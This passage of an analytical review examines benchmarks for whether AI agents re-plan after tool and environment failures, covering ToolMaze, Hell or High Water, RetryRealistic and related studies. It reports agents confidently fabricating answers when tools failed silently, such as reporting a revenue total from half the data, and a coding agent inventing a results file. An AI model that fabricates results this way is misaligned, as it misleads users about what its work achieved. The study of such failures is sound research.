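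In *From Failures to Supervision*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) held out tasks and scenes instead. In their simulated household tasks, a cabinet might close unexpectedly, an appliance might switch on or off, or an action might fail. On 21 new combinations of task and scene, recovery training raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate from 33% to 76%.

In the held-out combinations, the trained model succeeded on 71% of familiar tasks in new scenes, 69% of new tasks in familiar scenes, and 33% of new tasks in new scenes. The last figure is consistent with one success in three attempts, so it is weak evidence. The same types of disturbance occurred in training and testing, so the model could already have learned to reopen a closed cabinet. These results are evidence that it can recognise such problems and apply the remedies in new surroundings.

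### Leaving out one class at a time

A stricter test removes a whole class of failure from training. With seven classes, a developer would train seven agents, each with a different class left out, and an eighth agent on all the classes. The developer would then test all eight agents and the untrained model on every class.

In an invented example, the untrained model recovers from 35% of the failures in a class. The agent trained on all the classes recovers from 85% of them, while the agent trained on the other six recovers from 40%. Training that includes the class therefore adds 50 points, but training on the other classes adds only 5. The share of the gain that transfers is

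(40 − 35) / (85 − 35) = 10%.

Most of the improvement depended on practice with that kind of failure, which suggests that the agent mainly learned specific fixes. If the held-out figure were 75%, then 80% of the gain would transfer. In that case, specific fixes could not explain most of the improvement, but a general recovery routine still could.

*AgentRobustBench* describes a three-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with altered tool information. The training left out the whole class of failures that occur while a tool is running, but the trained model still recovered about 27% of the performance lost to them. The paper attributes this to "a more persistent retry policy", which is a simple explanation that doesn't involve re-planning.

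The developer therefore needs to leave some remedies out of training, as well as some errors. Vuddanti and colleagues list 11 common errors and recommend retrying as part of the response to six of them, including timeouts and overloaded servers. If a developer left out only timeouts, the agent could still learn to retry from the other five. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and Lu, 2026) has a more useful grouping, which sorts more than 2,000 robot failures by whether the robot must repeat an action, adapt it, restore an object's state or restore the surroundings. A developer could train a robot on the first two groups and test it on the others.

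*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes training disturbances that the researchers generated automatically, without knowing the variations in the test. This prevents them from tailoring the training to the test, but the two sets can still overlap by chance, so it does not guarantee that the kinds of failure in the test were left out of training.

Other 2026 studies also hold out whole kinds of failure. *CAPABLE* (2026) trains a robot policy only on arms with one joint, from a set of four, permanently locked. It then tests the policy on faults in a joint that never failed in training. These include the familiar permanent lock and five new kinds of fault, such as extra friction, a weakened motor and a lock that starts partway through the task. Testing the familiar lock on the new joint lets the researchers separate the effect of a new joint from that of a new kind of fault.

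*AOI* (2026) reports on a system trained to diagnose faults in cloud computing services. The researchers trained it on 23 tasks and tested it on 63 others, which included 15 fault types absent from training. It detected 90.9% of faults, 36 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet, but its accuracy at locating them fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. These percentages match 5 and 4 tasks out of 22, so the fall may be a single task. The researchers conclude that the system learned how to diagnose faults instead of memorising solutions. The detection result partly supports this, but the system did not get better at locating faults, which an agent usually needs to do before it can plan around them.

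### Clean runs and equally hard classes

Every class also needs matched fault-free runs. If the agent completes only half of the tasks in the held-out class when nothing goes wrong, a recovery rate of 40% is close to the best it could achieve. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers 1,920 trials with six models, and two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. If the researchers had assumed that fault-free runs always agree, they would have attributed much of the agents' ordinary inconsistency to the faults.

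Some classes of failure are also harder to recover from than others, even after training. π0 did much worse on the hard scenarios in FSR-Bench than on the easy ones, although it had trained on both. Sentry's agents overcame 92.6% of invalid actions but only 64.0% of failures to make progress. If a developer trained an agent on an easy class and tested it on a hard one, the lower score could be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

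To avoid this, the developer should compare results within the same class. In the example above, suppose even the agent trained on all seven classes recovered from only 45% of the failures in the held-out class. The available gain would be 10 points instead of 50, so a held-out score of 40% would mean that half of that gain had transferred.

The mix of failures can also differ between agents. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that in one simulated shop, errors in keeping track of the situation made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. If the developer waits for failures to occur naturally, a difference in the mix can be mistaken for a difference in the ability to recover. Injecting the same failures for every agent avoids this problem.

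Small samples can mislead. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings about suspicious tool outputs. When a tool returned the wrong type of data, the warnings raised one model's completed tasks from 6 to 8 out of 9 in an initial sample but lowered them from 13 to 11 out of 16 in a second. In the invented example, the difference between 35% and 40% would have a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 independent runs per figure. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 750 runs per figure.

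### Fixes already in the pretraining data

Even a failure held out of the agent's training may appear in the underlying model's pretraining data. Developers of language models often keep this data private, and public text is full of error messages and their fixes. Vuddanti and colleagues compiled their recovery strategies partly from software documentation and from Stack Overflow and GitHub Issues, where programmers discuss faults. A model pretrained on public web text may well have learned from the same pages. In Vuddanti and colleagues' main test, models without recovery training still recovered from 22% to 50% of failures.

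Comparing each agent with the untrained model partly controls for what both learned in pretraining. But training on six classes of failure might teach the model to use fixes it already knew for the seventh. A large transfer would then show that the model had become better at using its existing knowledge, not at working out new remedies.

One response is to invent the failure. Suppose that every rate tool refuses any currency that appeared in the previous rate request, even if that request failed. After fetching the euro-dollar rate, the agent cannot fetch the dollar-pound rate, and repeating the request never helps. It must first request an unrelated rate, such as yen-franc. This rule is unlikely to appear on any programming forum. Inventing only a new error message would make a much weaker test, because the old remedy might still work.

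An invented rule can still resemble a real one. Many services make users wait between requests, and an agent that has learned to do something else and try again later could make the unrelated request the rule requires without understanding why it works. An agent may also fail only because the rule was too strange or too hard to infer. Once the researchers publish the test, it may end up in the training data of later models.

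A researcher could also use a model with public training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and its search tool, OLMoTrace, finds passages in that data that match a model's output word for word. If an OLMo agent converted euros through dollars, the researcher could check whether its explanation appeared in the training data. A match would show that the wording was available to the model, but not that the model had used it. Finding no match would also be weak evidence, because the data could describe the same method in other words, such as in a textbook passage on "cross rates", the usual term for this calculation. The result might also not apply to a more capable model with private data.

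With public data and enough computing power, researchers could run a more direct experiment by pretraining two copies of a small model, one on all the data and one without any document they could find that describes the fix. If both copies found the fix equally often, those documents probably would not explain the success, though documents about similar problems might still have helped.

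## Tests in which the old plan can no longer work

Experimenters can control which actions work during a test, even though they usually can't control what a model learned in pretraining. They can arrange a failure that retrying can't fix, so that the agent can reach the goal only by taking a different course of action. The dead exchange-rate tool in fault 3 is one example.

The test is informative only if repeating the failed action always fails. Otherwise, an agent can pass just by retrying. Returning to the old path must fail too. Park and Lee's robots brought their arms back to a demonstrated movement, which was a recovery but not a new plan. The experimenter also has to know beforehand that another route works. If no other route exists, even the best possible agent fails, and if the experimenter has overlooked one, a good recovery may be marked wrong.

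### Task graphs with planned faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark built around these conditions. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task is a graph in which every node is a tool call and every arrow passes the output of one call to a later one. For example, one request asks for Apple's share price in euros, which requires looking up the price and then converting it. A language model assembles the graph first, so the researchers can list all the valid sequences of calls by computer. Another model then turns the graph into an ordinary request. The researchers keep the request only if a separate model can work out the original graph from it.

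The tasks come in four levels, with 100 tasks in each.

| Level | What is left if a tool dies | Average number of calls | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing, so the agent should stop and report the problem | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | A substitute for one step, made up of one tool or several | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A different chain of several tools | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Two or more such choices within one task | 11.0 | 6 on average |

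Zhu and colleagues count 200 valid routes across C3's 100 tasks, so an agent that loses one route has, on average, one alternative to find. They nonetheless describe C3 as offering a combinatorial space of recovery paths.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. With an explicit transient fault, the tool returns a message such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" on the first call only. With an explicit permanent fault, it returns a message such as "Tool Permanently Removed" on every call. With the two silent faults, it returns wrong data in the normal format, such as a negative price or the weather for a different city, either once or every time. A careful reader should be able to spot the mistake without outside information.

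The benchmark fixes the location of each fault in advance. If a task offers alternatives, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first and leaves the others working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by a lucky first choice, and every agent receives the same faulty response.

Zhu and colleagues use three measures. The success rate is the share of all runs that end in success. The recovery rate counts only the runs that met the fault, and is the share of them in which the agent recovered. Recovering means retrying after a transient fault, taking another route, or stopping when the task has become impossible. An agent can recover and still fail the task later for another reason. The recovery cost of a run that met the fault is

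1 − S × c* / max(c, c*),

where c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not. An agent that used eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5, and a failed run has a cost of 1.

The average cost can mislead because it includes runs that never reached the fault, each with a cost of zero. With one step to replace and an explicit permanent fault, Qwen3.5-397B has an average cost of 0.24, slightly better than GLM-5.1's 0.28. But Qwen completed only 39% of these tasks, while GLM completed 67%. Qwen's recovery rate of 56.67% is consistent with 34 recoveries in 60 runs, which would mean that about 40 of its runs went wrong before the fault and added zeros to the average.

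### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt doesn't mention failures. The other warns that tools may fail, tells the agent to check whether returned data makes sense, and mentions that different combinations of tools may do the same job. It also tells the agent to stop and explain if no available approach can complete a required step. The table shows success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over the four levels.

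| Fault | Standard prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.25% |
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.25% |

The abstract calls re-planning a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting", which is clearly too strong for explicit transient faults. On those, a general warning brought Claude almost back to its fault-free success rate, so it was already able to retry but often didn't. The results section calls prompting a partial mitigation, which fits the other three faults better. Even with the warning, Claude completed only about a quarter of the tasks with silent faults. *Outcome Monitors* used ToolMaze tasks to test warnings aimed at such faults.

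The hint also prompts the agent to look for bad data and consider other combinations of tools, without specifying which combination to use. An agent that succeeds only with the hint may be able to find a new route but unable to recognise on its own that it needs one.

The success rates for permanent faults cover both finding an alternative and, at level C1, where none exists, stopping. With the hint, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on explicit permanent faults rose by 12 points, from 34.75% to 46.75%. Its C1 rate rose from 5% to 39%, which accounts for 8.5 of the 12 points, so most of the gain came from stopping when no alternative existed. For Claude, stopping accounts for only 3.75 of the 12.5 points gained.

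With the hint, GPT-5.5's recovery rate on explicit permanent faults rose from about 19% to 86% at C1 but fell from 11% to 5% at C3, where another route always exists, probably because it stopped at both levels. An average over the levels would hide the drop at C3, so a test of re-planning should report separately on tasks that can still succeed. The grading may not always distinguish these tasks from ones that can't, since one published example run at C2 counts as a success even though the agent stopped when a substitute existed.

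The evidence for the claim about scaling is weaker than the evidence for the claim about prompting. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 points in fault-free success but only 4.88 points in the recovery rate. The models come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size. Most of them also recovered from very few silent faults, which lowers the average recovery rate for large and small models alike.

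### Swapping a tool or changing the whole chain

An agent can replace a dead tool without making a new plan. On many C2 tasks, a routine that calls another tool with the same kind of output works. ToolMaze's levels show how much this matters. The table shows success rates with the hint, with and without an explicit permanent fault.

| Model | C2, no fault | C2, dead tool | C3, no fault | C3, dead tool |
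|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 70% | 79% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 75% | 69% | 41% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80% | 69% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46% | 51% | 38% | 15% |

A dead tool lowered success only slightly when a substitute for that step was available, but by about half when the agent had to switch to a different chain. Without a fault, the first three models did equally well at both levels, so the C3 tasks weren't inherently harder, at least for those models. When the fault was transient, Claude did about as well at C3 (80%) as at C2 (82%), so it could evidently notice an explicit error in a C3 task and retry.

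This is the pattern we would expect from agents that rely on a swapping routine. At C3, replacing only the dead tool doesn't help, because the rest of the old chain depends on an output that the agent can no longer get. The agent has to drop several planned calls together and find another set that fits. The gap is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, though smaller differences in these figures might be. Zhu and colleagues apparently ran the fault-free tasks twice with the same prompt, and one model's score at C2 rose from 33% to 47%.

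Success at C3 is better evidence of re-planning than success at C2, but it isn't conclusive. If the two chains belong to rival services, a routine like "start again with the other service" would be enough to succeed. A model that succeeds on 35% of the tasks might be re-planning on all of those, or following a slightly broader routine that happens to fit them.

An experimenter can make simple substitution fail in some cases by giving the obvious substitute a flaw that matters only for some goals. Suppose the euro-pound tool stops working and a paid service offers the same rate. If the user has set no budget, the agent should use the paid service. If the user has said to spend nothing, it should convert through the dollar with the free tools. The failure and the error message are the same in both cases, so a routine triggered only by the error gives the wrong response in one of them.

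### Backup plans among thousands of functions

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) makes the search for an alternative much larger. The benchmark has 830 test questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. The functions have names such as "function_987", so an agent can't guess what they do from similar code it saw in training. It has to search for functions by description and read their documentation.

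Every question can be answered by at least two routes that have no functions in common. In one example, a user asks for the ID numbers and salaries of everyone who reports to Shelley. One function takes a manager's first name and returns the answer directly. Another route looks up Shelley's ID, 205, and passes it to a function that lists a given manager's staff. The test permanently disables the first useful function the agent tries and leaves the other route intact.

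Qwen2.5-72B solved this example. The direct function returned a message that it was unavailable. The model then found the function that needs a manager's ID. It didn't have Shelley's, so it searched twice before finding a way to look it up. The new course depended on the goal and on what the remaining functions required. But looking up an ID before using it is common in database work, so the model may have combined familiar steps.

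The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No function disabled | First useful function disabled | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

None of these is a reasoning model, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the percentages no longer reflect what agents can do. The comparison between conditions is still useful. The agents fell short even though the error message was explicit and included an instruction to try a different function. Such a message leaves little to diagnose and points to the right kind of response, so it would help a routine as much as a planner.

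The agents did much worse when they had more functions to choose from. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a short list of functions in the prompt and no search tool. When the list contained only the three functions that the question needed, disabling one barely affected Qwen2.5. With 81 functions, its accuracy after a failure dropped below 40%. Gemini failed 211 questions with three functions and 510 with 81. In more than half of those 510, the right function was in the prompt but Gemini never used it.

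Agents did no worse when the backup plan needed several calls than when it needed one. Llama 3.3, for instance, succeeded on 49.5% of the questions that left it a route with several calls and on only 30.0% of those that left it a single call. This doesn't necessarily contradict ToolMaze, because the two groups of questions aren't comparable. The agent's first choice decides which route remains, so an agent has to find the single-call route only if it started on the longer one, which often means that it had already overlooked the direct function. ToolMaze, by contrast, sets the level of each task before the agent starts.

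### Alternative routes on a working computer

When a task can still be completed, ToolMaze and *Hell or High Water* generally give an agent no credit for either admitting failure or inventing an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) distinguishes between these two responses. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, a database, a command line and a small local web server. It has nine types of fault and 30 tasks, each with a designed alternative route and a known correct answer. The study tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults.

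| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Confident fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

"Honest failure" includes runs that ended without any answer. The share of correct runs, which ranges from 19% to 68%, doesn't measure how often agents re-planned. Three of the nine faults are transient and clear on half of all retries, so a fixed retry would often pass. In another 118 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Kaynar and colleagues also don't give success rates for the fault-free runs, so it is hard to know how many errors the faults caused.

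The six permanent faults are closer to the control described above, because retrying never works. Agents found a correct answer in 58.6% of runs with a missing resource, about as often as with a timeout (60.0%), but in only 6.6% of runs with a file they had no permission to read. These figures fit the idea that agents are familiar with only some workarounds. When a file is missing, for instance, an obvious next step is to list the folder and look for the right name.

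In another experiment on the permission fault, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions, which the standard set-up prevents. DeepSeek's correct recoveries on the same 24 tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while those of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from zero to 4.2%. Changing the permissions is the stock remedy for this error. DeepSeek could apply it reliably, but seldom found the designed alternative when the remedy was blocked. Respect for the file's permissions can't easily explain this, since DeepSeek readily changed them when it could.

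Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned only part of the data and gave no error (38.3% of runs). In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Among runs with permanent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. So agents more often fabricated an answer because they failed to notice that they needed a new plan than because they struggled to find one. A test of planning ability should not count runs in which the agent missed the problem as failures to plan.

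### Moved objects, new recipes and robots

Experimenters can also invalidate a plan by changing the world while leaving the agent's tools alone. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text environment with household chores. At a random step in each run, they moved the object the agent needed, so returning to its old place always failed.

The study compared three versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model: one with no extra training, one trained on 2,000 expert runs, and one, MAP-4B, trained on about 2,000 runs in which a stronger model explored the surroundings before acting.

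| Model | Success, object stays | Success, object moves | Re-exploration rate | Steps after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.5% | 45.6% | 62.8% | 11.2 |
| Trained on expert runs | 78.2% | 64.8% | 69.0% | 13.0 |
| MAP-4B | 87.1% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 7.3 |

MAP-4B lost 7.6 points when the object moved, compared with about 13 for each of the others. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it understands its environment causally and doesn't rely on memorised sequences. The measures can't support that conclusion. The re-exploration rate is the share of runs in which the agent goes to any other location after the move, whether or not it has noticed that the object is gone. The step count runs from the move to the end of the task, so an agent that is generally faster will score better. Measuring the extra steps the move caused would require comparing each run with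 one from the same point in which the object stayed in place.

A search routine could also pass the test. ALFWorld tasks normally start with the agent looking through cupboards and drawers for an object, and an agent can keep looking when it finds an empty shelf. If the object moves before the agent has found it, the agent has no old plan to give up. MAP-4B had practised exploration in the training portion of ALFWorld, which may well have strengthened this routine.

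Experimenters can also change the recipes that players use to combine materials in the game Minecraft. A furnace normally takes eight blocks of cobblestone, which players need a pickaxe to mine, and a capable language model probably knows this from pretraining. Suppose an experimenter changes the recipe to eight logs, which players can collect by hand. The old plan now fails however often the agent repeats it, and the agent can't recall the new recipe because it exists only in this test.

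An agent could make the furnace without re-planning, either by following the new recipe if the game displays it or by trying one material after another if it doesn't. Changes to the rest of the plan are better evidence of re-planning. An agent that re-plans will skip the pickaxe it no longer needs and go straight to the trees, while one that has only corrected the recipe may still make a pickaxe first. Transition-revaluation tests likewise check whether a change in one place alters a choice made elsewhere.

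Robot benchmarks seldom rule out a return to the old plan. In the *LIBERO-RECOVER* failures that call for repeating or adapting an action, the old plan still works once the robot has corrected its movement. In those that call for restoring an object or the surroundings, the robot has to add steps, such as standing a fallen cup upright before grasping it, but can then carry on as before. Recovering from these failures could show that a robot can work out the missing steps, provided its training didn't include them. To test whether it can replace the plan itself, an experimenter would need damage that the robot can't undo, such as a jammed drawer, and another acceptable place to put the object.

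### Weak search or low effort

An agent that fails these tests may still be able to re-plan. It may have looked for an alternative and not found it, or it may not have tried very hard. This objection is especially serious for *Hell or High Water*. Wang and colleagues classified the failures and found that, for every model, more than half occurred when the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, so the agent couldn't have included it in a new plan.

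Poor search alone can produce the whole fall in accuracy. Suppose an agent responds perfectly to every failure but has only a 70% chance of finding each of two routes, independently. With nothing disabled, it needs to find only one route and succeeds on 1 − 0.3² = 91% of questions. If the test disables the first route it finds, the agent needs to find both and succeeds on 0.7² = 49%. That is a relative fall of 46%, slightly larger than any in the table of results.

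A simple control would remove the first route before the task begins. If the agent still succeeds 49% of the time, its problem is finding another route, and the failure during the task did no further damage. If it succeeds 80% of the time in the control but only 49% when the route fails midway, it has trouble abandoning a plan. Neither ToolMaze nor *Hell or High Water* includes this comparison, so the low scores at C3 could also mean that the models rarely find the second chain even when no failure interrupts them.

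The evidence on effort is mixed. Claude did much better on transient faults after a warning, which suggests that it hadn't been using its full abilities. In RetryRealistic, a second, stronger model watched the agents, sent them corrective instructions and checked their answers. This raised the share of correct runs from 45.6% to 56.3%, with the largest gains for the two Llama agents. They could evidently carry out more recoveries than they started on their own, but the stronger model may have supplied the idea for the new plan.

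But when Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out any reasoning, correct recoveries hardly changed (45.5%), while fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The reasoning seems to have helped agents notice bad data but not find another way to the answer. In *Hell or High Water*, runs that ended in a wrong answer also took more turns than successful ones, so those agents hadn't failed by giving up early. Harder questions take longer, though, so this doesn't prove that extra effort is useless.

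## Tests that change the error message but not the failure

Many of the failures described so far came with an error message, and an agent could respond to the message without checking whether its task was still on course. Experimenters can test for this by changing the message while keeping the failure the same.

### Four combinations of failure and message

The agent that converts euros to pounds and emails the result may or may not have hit a real failure, and may or may not have received an error message. The table compares an agent that tracks its progress towards the goal with one that starts its recovery routine only when it sees an error message.

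| | Error message | No error message |
|---|---|---|
| Something failed | The rate tool is dead and returns "404". Both agents respond. | The rate tool returns last month's rate. The first agent may spot the old date and look for another source. The second emails the wrong figure. |
| Nothing failed | The email went out, but the email tool returns "timeout". The first agent looks in the sent folder and stops. The second sends the email again. | Every tool works. Both agents carry on. |

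The two agents behave differently only when the message and the facts disagree. Even then, the first agent needs some clue to the facts. If the old rate had no date and looked plausible, no agent could tell that it was wrong.

Experimenters can also keep the failure and the content of the message the same, and change only where the message appears or who seems to have written it. An agent that responds to the failure itself should act much the same way each time.

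### Failures without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares explicit and silent failures in the same 24 tasks, which include managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each faulty run contained one of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, an error that rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or a silent change to the returned data, such as moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

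Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit failure, 58.8% of runs with a silent one, and 26.8% of fault-free runs. If agents raise false alarms just as often in faulty runs, the corrected detection rate is (91.3 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 88%, for explicit failures and about 44% for silent ones.

The three explicit faults call for different responses, but agents detected them at almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%. This supports the study's conclusion that agents watch for errors more than they check the content of results. But the size of the gap also depends on how obvious the wrong data was. A figure that is 20% too high can look ordinary, and even an ideal agent would miss it without something to compare it with. ToolMaze's silent faults are fairer because a careful reader should be able to spot them, and agents did badly on those too.

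The study also paired three reasoning models, which think at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates didn't reliably differ between the two groups.

The study defines "replanning" very broadly, as any first action after the fault that uses a different tool or different arguments from the failed call. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step of its old plan therefore counts as replanning, while an agent that sensibly repeats a call after a timeout doesn't. Noticing fewer problems and "replanning" more could partly be the same behaviour, so the result isn't good evidence that reasoning models re-plan more. The judge also relied only on the agents' words, so it missed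 any problem that an agent noticed but didn't mention.

In one family, the study added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of silent failures hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Whether a missed failure counts against planning

An agent that recovers only when it sees an error message may still be re-planning, because a planner has to notice a failure before it can plan around it. Suppose a re-planner and an agent with a good routine both notice 90% of explicit failures and 60% of silent ones, and each overcomes 80% of the failures it notices. Both recover from 72% of explicit failures and 48% of silent ones. The drop is the same for both, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence about whether an agent is planning.

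Comparing recovery rates only for failures the agent noticed would be more useful. If an agent overcame 80% of the explicit failures it noticed but only 20% of the silent ones it noticed, its response would probably depend on the text of the error message. The comparison would still need care, because the silent failures an agent notices may be the easy ones.

Another test supplies the missing signal to see whether the agent then recovers. *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that a certain price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged but attaches a notice that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The researchers tested four models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, all at the two hardest levels. The models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the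 notices and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them.

A follow-up experiment points to the list of tools, rather than re-planning prompted by the warning, as the explanation for this result. When the researchers removed the list and kept the warning, agents did no better than with no notice. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. With 114 pairs of runs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning, but the warning alone clearly doesn't account for the main result.

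The list also gave the agent part of a new plan, since it named substitutes for the faulty tool and the first tool of each alternative chain. The researchers took these from ToolMaze's own files. After 48.6% of the notices, the agent switched to one of the listed substitutes. It still had to work out any remaining steps, and most runs failed even with the notice. So these agents seem to have had trouble both noticing failures and finding another route.

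The researchers also let two of the models reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Without the notice, the two models together completed 27 of 160 runs, the same number as without the extra reasoning. This is only weak evidence against planning, because the agents may not have noticed the failures. With the notice, the extra reasoning raised completions only from 50 to 55.

### The same error in a different place

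A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model itself, a tool or the system. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether an error's position in the conversation affects what a model does next. Across their studies they used 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The first study had 60 invented scenarios with six tools for looking up things such as flights and parcels. Each scenario came with three kinds of error. The correct action was to repeat the call after a transient error, to change the argument named in the error message after a fixable error, and to stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access.

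The researchers either left the error in the tool's message or deleted the failed call and its result, then described them in a note at the end of the user's message. The note was worded as if it came from the software that runs the tools. They tested both versions with and without a sentence of guidance on what to do. The table shows the results without guidance for the six main models. Each average is the simple mean of the two rates before it, so a model that always retried or always stopped would average 50%.

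| Model | Error in tool message: retries transient | Stops on unrecoverable | Average | Error in note: retries transient | Stops on unrecoverable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 68.5% | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 2% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 100% | 56% | 95% | 100% | 97.5% |
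| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 93% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 66.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the six models retried after at most 37% of transient errors when the error was in the tool message. The note made all six retry almost every time, but their judgement didn't always improve. Qwen2.5-7B mostly replaced a habit of not retrying with a habit of retrying, even after most unrecoverable errors, so its average hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always retried in both versions.

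Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, by contrast, responded correctly to nearly all transient and unrecoverable errors when the errors appeared in a note. They could evidently tell the two kinds apart, although their behaviour with tool messages mostly hid this. A model that fails to retry may therefore still be able to diagnose the error correctly.

The conditions with guidance measure something different, because the guidance tells the model what to do. Its position still affected the results. When the guidance was in the tool message, Gemma 4 retried after 23% of transient errors and Qwen3-8B after 8%, but both retried every time when it was in the note. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an unrecoverable error when given the note, even with guidance. Changing the guidance to "Do not call any tool again" made no difference in 60 conversations. When a new user message was instead added after the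 failed call and its result, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

The second study tested this arrangement on new scenarios. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when they appeared in the tool message without guidance. It stopped after 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and added the note and guidance to the user's original message. When they left the failed call in place and put the same note and guidance in a new user message, it stopped every time. The 95% condition had no guidance, so comparing it with the other two can't isolate the effect of position.

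The new message was not generally better for other models. Actions were correct more often with it than with the earlier note, by an average of 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, but both differences disappear without the two Llama models. Woo and colleagues conclude that the structure of the conversation affects recovery, but caution that their results don't establish an internal mechanism.

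They then built the new message into the software that runs the models, which had to recognise and classify errors by itself. On ToolMaze's simplest level, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. They also tested a coding agent whose data service refused access. With the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent did so in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and often wrote a file of results it could only have invented.

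None of the correct actions in these tests requires a new plan. An agent could decide whether to retry, correct an argument or stop by looking up the error message in a table. The results are therefore evidence of how well models detect and diagnose errors, but much weaker evidence of whether they can re-plan.

### Copied calls and labelled speakers

Very small models may repeat a failed call without following a routine or a plan. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and compared how likely each was to write a failing call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failing call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript recorded the call and its error message.

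To find out why, Gumaan kept the failed call in the transcript and changed the message after it. The message reported a failure, reported a success, or simply acknowledged the call. The change in the log-probability of writing the call again then splits into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of marking it as failed.

The first part compares the neutral acknowledgement with a transcript that has no failed call. The second compares the failure message with the neutral acknowledgement. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the total was 13.9 in natural-log units, with 11.7 from the call's text and 2.2 from the failure message. Across the models, the text accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text already in the transcript, and whether the message reported failure or success made little difference.

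Deleting a failed attempt from the transcript isn't enough to produce a new plan. Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 tasks by itself. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When he deleted each failed attempt, the share rose to 80%, because the model saw the same transcript as before and always chose its most likely action. When he blocked exact repeats of failed calls, the share fell to 8%, but the model completed 42% of the tasks, the same as before.

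An agent that keeps repeating a failed call may therefore be copying its own text instead of following a learned rule to retry. Copying seems to matter less in larger models. Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger models of the same family, and most of the models that Woo and colleagues tested rarely repeated a call even when the failed one was still in their context.

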